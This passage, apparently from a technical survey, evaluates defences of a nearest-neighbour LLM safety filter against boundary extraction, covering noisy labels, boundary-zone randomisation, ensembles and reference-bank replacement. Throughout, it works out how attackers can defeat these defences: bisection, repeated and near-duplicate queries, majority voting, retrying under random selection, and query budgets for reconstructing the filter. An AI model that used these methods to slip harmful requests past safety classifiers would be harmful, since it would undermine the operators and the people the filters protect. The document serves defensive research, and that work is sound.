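The main method therefore does not protect a filter that returns only a label. It might still distort a returned risk score, but most of its effect comes from corrupting the relative probabilities of the less likely classes. A filter that only allows or blocks has just one less likely class, and a single number determines both probabilities, so it has no such relative probabilities to corrupt.

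An optional version does change labels. It applies the full change to a randomly chosen share of inputs, even if this alters the most probable class, and keeps the same choice whenever an input is repeated. With 10% of inputs chosen, label-only copies lost about 8.5 percentage points of accuracy on each dataset, while the protected classifier lost 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 7.9 on CIFAR-10. Ullah and Khojasteh define break-even as the copy losing one point for each point the classifier loses, since running a worse classifier would achieve that. Their label-changing version does only slightly better than break-even, and does worse when the share of chosen inputs is large.

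The argument about repetition covers identical inputs, and the attacker in these tests submitted each image only once. An attacker might weaken the defence by submitting near-copies of an image and taking the majority label. If five near-copies each have an independent 10% chance of a wrong label, the majority label is wrong less than 1% of the time.

Ullah and Khojasteh also tried changing labels only for inputs near a decision boundary. This lowered the classifier's accuracy by 0.3 points or less in the setting they recommend, but a copy trained only on the classifier's labels was about as accurate as before. That is unsurprising, because the defence changed at most 0.2% of the labels. They also measured accuracy on ordinary images, which is a poor test of how precisely a copy reproduces the boundary.

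### Randomising a zone around the boundary

Zheng, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *BDPL*, concentrate the noise where boundary searches end up. Their boundary differentially private layer sits between a two-class classifier and its users and processes each query as follows:

1. If the same input has arrived before, the layer returns the stored answer.
2. Otherwise, it moves the input a fixed distance up and down along each coordinate and checks whether any of these moves changes the label.
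3. If none does, it returns the true label.
4. If one does, the input lies in the boundary zone. The layer randomly keeps or reverses the label, returns the result and stores it.

In the 384 dimensions of kNNGuard's sentence encoder, the second step would take 768 extra classifications per query. This is practical for a bank of 100 because the operator needs to encode the text only once. However, the test can miss inputs in the zone if the operator measures straight-line distance. If the boundary slopes equally in all 384 coordinates, a step along one coordinate moves the input towards the boundary by only about a twentieth of the step's length, so the layer would randomise a much thinner zone than intended.

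The random step is a form of randomised response, a survey technique in which people sometimes give a false answer to a sensitive question so that no single answer exposes them. The layer keeps the true label with probability

p = 1/2 + √(e^(2ε) − 1)/(2 + 2e^ε)

where a smaller ε means more noise. At ε = 0.01, p is 53.5%, so an answer inside the zone is almost a coin toss. At ε = 1, p is 84%.

For any two inputs in the zone, the guarantee requires that, given both answers, the odds that the true labels match lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε. At ε = 0.01, the range is 0.99 to 1.01. Unlike ordinary differential privacy, the guarantee does not protect the stored examples.

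Zheng and colleagues tested the layer on two datasets, used to predict whether mushrooms are poisonous and whether adults earn more than $50,000 a year. For each, they protected a logistic regression and a small neural network, then attacked them with up to 20,000 line-search queries. With coordinates scaled from −1 to 1, a zone distance of 1/8 and ε = 0.01, the defence lowered the copy's fidelity inside the zone by up to 12 percentage points, but it had little effect during the first 5,000 queries.

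They also compared the layer with a defence that reversed labels at random everywhere, tuned to give copies the same overall fidelity. On the mushroom data, fidelity inside the zone was 5 to 7 points lower with the layer, so focusing the noise near the boundary protected the boundary better. The size of the zone affected fidelity more than ε did. Widening the zone from 1/64 to 1/8 lowered fidelity by up to 12 points, while reducing ε from 0.64 to 0.01 lowered it by at most 4.

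At the strongest setting, the layer changed a substantial share of answers. After 20,000 queries, it had left more than 80% of answers unchanged in three of the four tests, and a smaller share for the logistic regression on income data. In a safety filter, some of the changed answers would allow harmful inputs that the filter had previously blocked.

### What the guarantee leaves open

Zheng and colleagues say that an attacker cannot find the boundary within the zone, however many queries they send. The formal guarantee is narrower because it covers only two answers at a time. It also assumes that the two labels are equally likely to be the same or different before the attacker sees any answers, but an attacker who submits two almost identical texts has good reason to expect the same label.

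The stored answers prevent averaging over exact repeats, but not over different inputs on the same side of the boundary. At ε = 0.01, each answer is right 3.5 percentage points more often than a coin toss. Detecting a difference from a coin toss at two standard errors takes about 800 distinct inputs at ε = 0.01 and fewer than ten at ε = 1.

The zone can also reveal where the boundary is, much as near-boundary abstention does. In the single-neighbour, four-point example, suppose the edge x = 2 has a zone of 0.125 on each side. The attacker chooses a value of x and submits ten points with different values of y between 0 and 1. Outside the zone, all ten get the same answer. Inside it, all ten match only about 0.2% of the time, even at ε = 0.01. The attacker can therefore find both sides of the zone by bisecting on whether the answers are mixed, and the boundary lies halfway between them. Finding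 it to within about 0.005 takes roughly 150 queries instead of ten.

This calculation assumes a flat boundary and an attacker who can submit any vector. It still shows why other attacks may exceed the fidelity at which the experiments levelled off, which Zheng and colleagues interpret as a theoretical upper bound. Their attacker used ordinary line searches and did not try to exploit the randomness.

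Yan, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked the layer with repeated queries in *Monitoring-based Differential Privacy Mechanism Against Query-Flooding Parameter Duplication Attack*. For a classifier with a flat boundary in d dimensions, their attacker sends d + 1 suitably varied queries, repeats each one, averages the answers and solves for the boundary, which gives a copy of the classifier. The attacker keeps doubling the number of repeats until the averages are precise enough. The copies agreed with the protected classifiers on more than 80% of test inputs in all four datasets, close to the agreement reached without any defence.

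This evidence against the layer is weaker than it appears. Yan and colleagues set ε to 1, whereas Zheng and colleagues used values from 0.01 to 0.64. Yan and colleagues also do not mention the stored answers, which would return the same response to every exact repeat. Their result is a better guide to what happens when an operator does not store answers, or when an attacker can make harmless changes to each query.

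Yan and colleagues propose increasing the noise as queries accumulate. A monitor estimates how much the attacker has learned by comparing the queries and answers with the training data, and the defence reduces ε as this estimate approaches a limit. In their tests, the copy's accuracy stayed between 50% and 60%, but they acknowledge that the method mainly slows extraction. In a safety filter, an attacker could also deliberately increase the noise until the filter allowed about half of the harmful inputs in the boundary zone.

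### The parallel in digital watermarking

Designers of digital watermarks faced the same problem. A watermark is a faint pattern hidden in an image, for example to prove ownership, and a detector reports whether the pattern is present. Someone who wants to remove it can keep altering the image and querying the detector until the detector no longer finds the pattern. *Fraternal Twins* (Quiring, Arp and Rieck, 2017) shows that this is the same task as evading a classifier, and that attackers search for the decision boundary in the same ways.

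Some watermark detectors returned random answers near the boundary. This made simple line searches unreliable, but Quiring and colleagues conclude that randomisation cannot rule out successful attacks and mainly forces attackers to use more careful methods.

In their own experiment, they randomised a different region. The detector answered normally if an image resembled ordinary versions of the original, such as brighter or compressed copies, and at random otherwise. Resemblance was the average distance to the three nearest versions. The attack began with heavily distorted images, so many of its queries got random answers. In tests on 50 images, a suitable distance limit kept the watermark detectable after the attack and left the attacker with a badly damaged image. The attack succeeded with a looser limit, while a tighter one risked random answers for legitimate images and gave the attacker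 a second boundary to exploit.

A nearest-neighbour safety classifier could apply this rule with little extra computation, because it already computes the distances. But long inputs can be further from the bank than short ones, as Ronchetti found, so the limit could give many honest users with long prompts a random answer. The filter would also allow about half of the harmful prompts that were unlike anything in its bank. Blocking all unfamiliar inputs would prevent that, but it could expose the stored examples to the kind of attack that recovers face templates.

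## Do ensembles and changing reference banks help?

An operator can use several classifiers or keep replacing the reference bank instead of adding noise to one boundary. A fixed ensemble runs every input through the same classifiers, called members, and combines their answers by a fixed rule. Random selection picks one member to answer each query. Bank replacement uses a single classifier and periodically replaces its stored examples.

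### A fixed vote has a fixed boundary

A fixed ensemble always gives the same answer to the same input, so it has a single decision boundary, and bisection works on it as before. The boundary may be more complicated than that of any one member. Take three single-neighbour classifiers that each store a safe example at (0,0) and one unsafe example:

- A stores (4,0), so it blocks when x > 2.
- B stores (0,4), so it blocks when y > 2.
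- C stores (3,3), so it blocks when x + y > 3.

Suppose the ensemble blocks an input when at least two members do. Its boundary follows the line x + y = 3 to (1,2), turns along y = 2 to (2,2), goes down x = 2 to (2,1) and rejoins x + y = 3. An attacker can trace one member's straight boundary with 20 queries, and the four segments of the ensemble's boundary with about 80. Quiring and colleagues say it is often unclear whether complicated boundaries offer lasting protection, since attackers can still approximate them.

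kNNGuard is a small fixed ensemble, because it always combines its two branches' scores in the same way. Abdelfattah and colleagues added the sentence encoder to make classification reliable across different language models, not to hide the boundary. The combination doesn't always improve accuracy either. When Ronchetti tested hallucination detection on medium-length inputs with the long bank, the hidden-state branch had an AUROC of 0.649 alone and 0.610 after fusion. He recommends switching off the sentence encoder for that task.

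A large secret ensemble may offer more protection. *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning* (2019) analyses many independently generated random classifiers that reveal only their combined answer. One member's vote very probably does not change the answer to a given query, so the answer reveals nothing about that member. The paper also proves that an alteration that fools the ensemble must work against each member too, up to a limited failure rate. The attacker therefore has to fool classifiers they have learned almost nothing about. This argument needs many independent members, but kNNGuard has only two branches, and both use the same 100 examples.

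*Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) proposes giving each ensemble member its own secret key, which determines how it transforms images. A kNNGuard operator could similarly give each member a different secret system prompt. This would make it harder for an attacker to compute the members' scores offline, but the final label would still come from a fixed vote.

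### Random selection turns disagreement into a probability

If the operator picks A, B or C at random for each query, an input's chance of being blocked is the share of members that block it.

| Query | Members that block | Fixed vote | Chance of a block under random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | None | Allowed | 0 |
| (2.5, 0) | A | Allowed | 1/3 |
| (2.5, 1) | A and C | Blocked | 2/3 |
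| (3, 3) | A, B and C | Blocked | 1 |

An attacker can estimate these chances by repeating queries. If one member in three blocks an input, 12 repeats will all return "allowed" less than 1% of the time. The attacker can therefore bisect along the x-axis, using up to 12 repeats at each step, and locate A's edge at x = 2 in at most 120 queries. Distinguishing one blocking member from two takes about 33 repeats per point.

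With three members, the chance of a block jumps by a third at each member's boundary, so the number of repeats an attacker needs doesn't grow near the boundary as it does with a randomised threshold. More members make the jumps smaller, and with 50, an attacker needs about 10,000 repeats to tell 25 blocking members from 26.

Random selection also reveals parts of the members' boundaries that a fixed vote hides. For example, A's boundary crosses the x-axis at x = 2, but B and C outvote A there, so the fixed ensemble allows inputs on both sides and no query to it can detect the crossing.

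Random selection can also make evasion easier. The fixed vote always blocks (2.5, 1), but random selection allows it whenever B is chosen, so five attempts have an 87% chance of at least one success. An attacker may not need repeated attempts if one altered input can fool every model. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes random selection from three to six known models as a weak defence for this reason.

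### Experiments on ensembles under attack

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018), in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*, tested both designs against an attacker who saw only whether each input was accepted or rejected. Their ensemble was a random-subspace ensemble of 50 linear classifiers, each using a random half of the input's features. The five datasets included phishing pages, handwritten digits and mouse movements used to tell people from bots.

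The attacker first probed the classifier, then generated new attack inputs from the probes it accepted. The fixed ensemble accepted between 93% and almost 100% of these inputs, and its average differed from a single linear classifier's by only about one percentage point.

In the randomised version, the ensemble accepted an input with a probability based on its members' votes, much as if it had picked one member at random. This lowered the attack's success rate by 22.9% on average. The attacker then submitted each exploratory probe five times and kept only those accepted every time. An input accepted by half the members would pass that test about 3% of the time, so the attacker was left mostly with inputs that nearly all members accepted. This raised the success rate by 16.7%, to within 5.1% of the rate against the fixed ensemble.

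These attackers wanted any input that the classifier would accept. Someone with a particular harmful request has less freedom, and Sethi and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble can force such an attacker to change more features.

*Leveraging Sociological Models for Predictive Analytics* (2012) gives more favourable evidence from a spam filter. Randomly alternating between two classifiers with different features kept accuracy at 86.8% on attack emails, compared with 66.1% for a single classifier. But the attacks were computed from the classifiers themselves, so the test didn't measure what an attacker could learn from repeated queries.

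*Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, points out that randomised classifiers must still give mostly correct labels to be useful, and that an attacker can train a good copy on those labels. One defence, which randomly varied a classifier's weights, reduced evasion success only from 80% to 65% on some datasets.

In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Rashid and Such (2023) compared voting with several designs that change over time. A fixed majority vote gave minimal protection against query attacks. One design meant to choose members at random always chose the same one in practice, because its optimiser computed that this was best. Designs with different types of members and answers that actually varied did better in some tests, but attackers still evaded them in others.

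We found no comparable experiment with nearest-neighbour members, but such ensembles might leak more in the following way. Suppose that for each query, a single-neighbour filter tosses a coin for every stored example and uses only those that come up heads. The nearest example then decides the answer half the time, the second nearest a quarter of the time and the third nearest an eighth. If the three nearest are unsafe, safe and unsafe, the filter blocks the input at least 62.5% of the time. The block rate is therefore a weighted vote of the neighbours, which an attacker with label-only access could not otherwise see.

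Sethi and colleagues suggest keeping some information out of the answers. They trained the public classifier on half the features and used the rest only to look for suspicious inputs. Attacks still succeeded about 99% of the time, but the share of successful inputs that fell where classifiers trained on different features disagreed rose from 0.2–22% to 7.5–65%, depending on the dataset. The public classifier lost up to 4.6 percentage points of accuracy. A nearest-neighbour filter could similarly use a second bank only for monitoring, which would leak nothing as long as users couldn't see how the operator reacted to what it flagged.

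### How often the bank would have to change

Replacing the reference bank makes the answers an attacker has already collected out of date. This suits nearest-neighbour filters because it requires no training. Abdelfattah and colleagues built kNNGuard's 100-example bank in 7.95 seconds and a bank of 13,854 prompts in 6.89 minutes. Fine-tuning the same base model took 6.97 hours.

If a reconstruction takes Q queries and the attacker can send r queries a day across all accounts, the operator must replace the bank within Q/r days. The table applies this limit to the earlier estimates for attackers who can submit any vector.

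| Attacker's task | Q | Time at 1,000 queries a day | Time at one query a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one evasion by bisection | 10 | 14 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Draw the two edges of the four-point boundary | 47 | 68 minutes | 47 seconds |
| Reconstruct one flat piece in 384 dimensions | 3,840 | 3.8 days | 64 minutes |
| Reconstruct all 2,500 pieces of an idealised filter | 2.8 million | 7.7 years | 32 days |

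At one query a second, replacing the bank daily would interrupt the full reconstruction after about 3% of its queries, but an attacker would finish the other three tasks within 65 minutes. Even replacing the bank every eight seconds would barely interrupt the ten-query search. Q should therefore be the number of queries that gives an attacker useful knowledge, which may be far smaller than the number needed for a complete copy.

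The 7.95 seconds also don't include the time needed to find, label and check the examples. Replacing the whole bank every day without reusing any would take 36,500 labelled examples a year.

The trigger for each change also matters. Rashid and Such found that when a design changed after a certain number of queries, attackers could detect this by resubmitting the same input until the answer changed. They could then keep an attack short enough to finish before the next change. Rashid and Such recommend changing on a schedule or at random, independently of user activity. An attacker can still detect a replacement by resending a few texts from near the old boundary. If each has a 30% chance of getting a new label, resending ten will reveal the change 97% of the time.

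### What an attacker keeps after a replacement

The timing calculation assumes that a new bank makes everything the attacker knows useless, but replacing only part of the bank clearly doesn't. Suppose the operator of the idealised 100-example filter replaces five of the 50 safe examples and five of the 50 unsafe ones. The remaining 45 of each kind form 2,025 pairs, so 81% of the original 2,500 bisectors stay in place, although the part of each that lies on the boundary may change. Replacing half of each kind leaves 25% of the bisectors in place.

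Even a completely new bank may produce a similar boundary if the operator draws it from the same source to enforce the same policy. In the four-point example, replacing the unsafe example at (4,0) with one at (3.6,0) moves the edge from x = 2 to x = 1.8. An input at x = 1.9 no longer gets through, but one at x = 1.7 still does. An attacker can prepare for small changes like this by staying further from the old edge. The attacker can also find the new edge faster, because searching between 1.7 and 2.3 takes seven queries instead of ten.

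Frequent replacement also gives a blocked request more chances to get through, as random selection does, but more slowly. If 10% of the possible banks would allow the request and the operator draws a new bank each day, an attacker who tries once a day has a 90% chance of success within 22 days.

*What's in the box?!* (2021) shows that an attacker's knowledge of one classifier can be mostly useless against another if the two differ enough. It describes four image classifiers deliberately made to have different weaknesses. Attacks built with full access to some of them reduced those classifiers' accuracy to nearly zero, but a classifier left out of the attack still labelled many of the altered images correctly. Two reference banks drawn from the same pool have no such built-in difference.

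Ronchetti's results show that a bank's composition matters. Mixing short and long examples in one bank lowered the fused AUROC on short moderation prompts from 0.810 to 0.791 with one model and from 0.746 to 0.700 with the other. The results don't show how similar the decisions from two banks would be, because these banks differed in example length by design and AUROC doesn't measure agreement between classifiers.

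To measure the overlap, an experimenter could draw many banks from the same pool and compare them in pairs on:

- the share of inputs blocked by either bank that both block
- their agreement on inputs within a fixed distance of the old boundary
- the share of harmful inputs wrongly allowed by the old bank that the new one also allows
- the number of queries needed to update a copy of the old filter, compared with starting again

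Overall agreement would be as misleading here as it is for extracted copies, because both filters allow most traffic. The timing calculation depends on the last measure. If updating a copy takes a tenth as many queries as building one, the operator has to replace the bank ten times as often.

### Costs in accuracy, consistency and auditing

An operator can make an ensemble harder to evade by blocking an input whenever any member flags it. Rashid and Such found this rule more robust than a majority vote, but it produced many more false alarms. If three members each flag 0.5% of harmless prompts, and no prompt is flagged by more than one member, the ensemble blocks 1.5% of harmless prompts.

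Running every member also takes more computation, in proportion to the size of the ensemble. *PuriDefense* (2024), which randomises the processing of images before classification, uses about as much computation as a single model because it selects components at random. Running every member adds little computation when nearest-neighbour members share an encoder, since the filter encodes each input only once, but members with different system prompts would each need a separate pass through the language model.

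Random selection makes the filter inconsistent for honest users. If one of three members disagrees with the others about a request, two identical submissions get different answers 44% of the time. In one of the changing designs that Rashid and Such tested, answers to repeated inputs varied by an average of 2.7% on one dataset and 5.7% on another. Replacing the bank keeps answers consistent between changes, but a request that was allowed before a change may be blocked after it.

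Auditing would probably become harder too. To explain or reproduce a decision, the operator would need to know which ensemble member or bank made it and keep a copy of that member or bank. Keeping copies may conflict with deleting users' messages, and each replacement exposes new examples to the privacy attacks described earlier. Every new bank would need testing before use and might need a new threshold. At one minute per label, a reviewer would need an hour and 40 minutes a day to check 100 new examples, far longer than it takes to build the bank.
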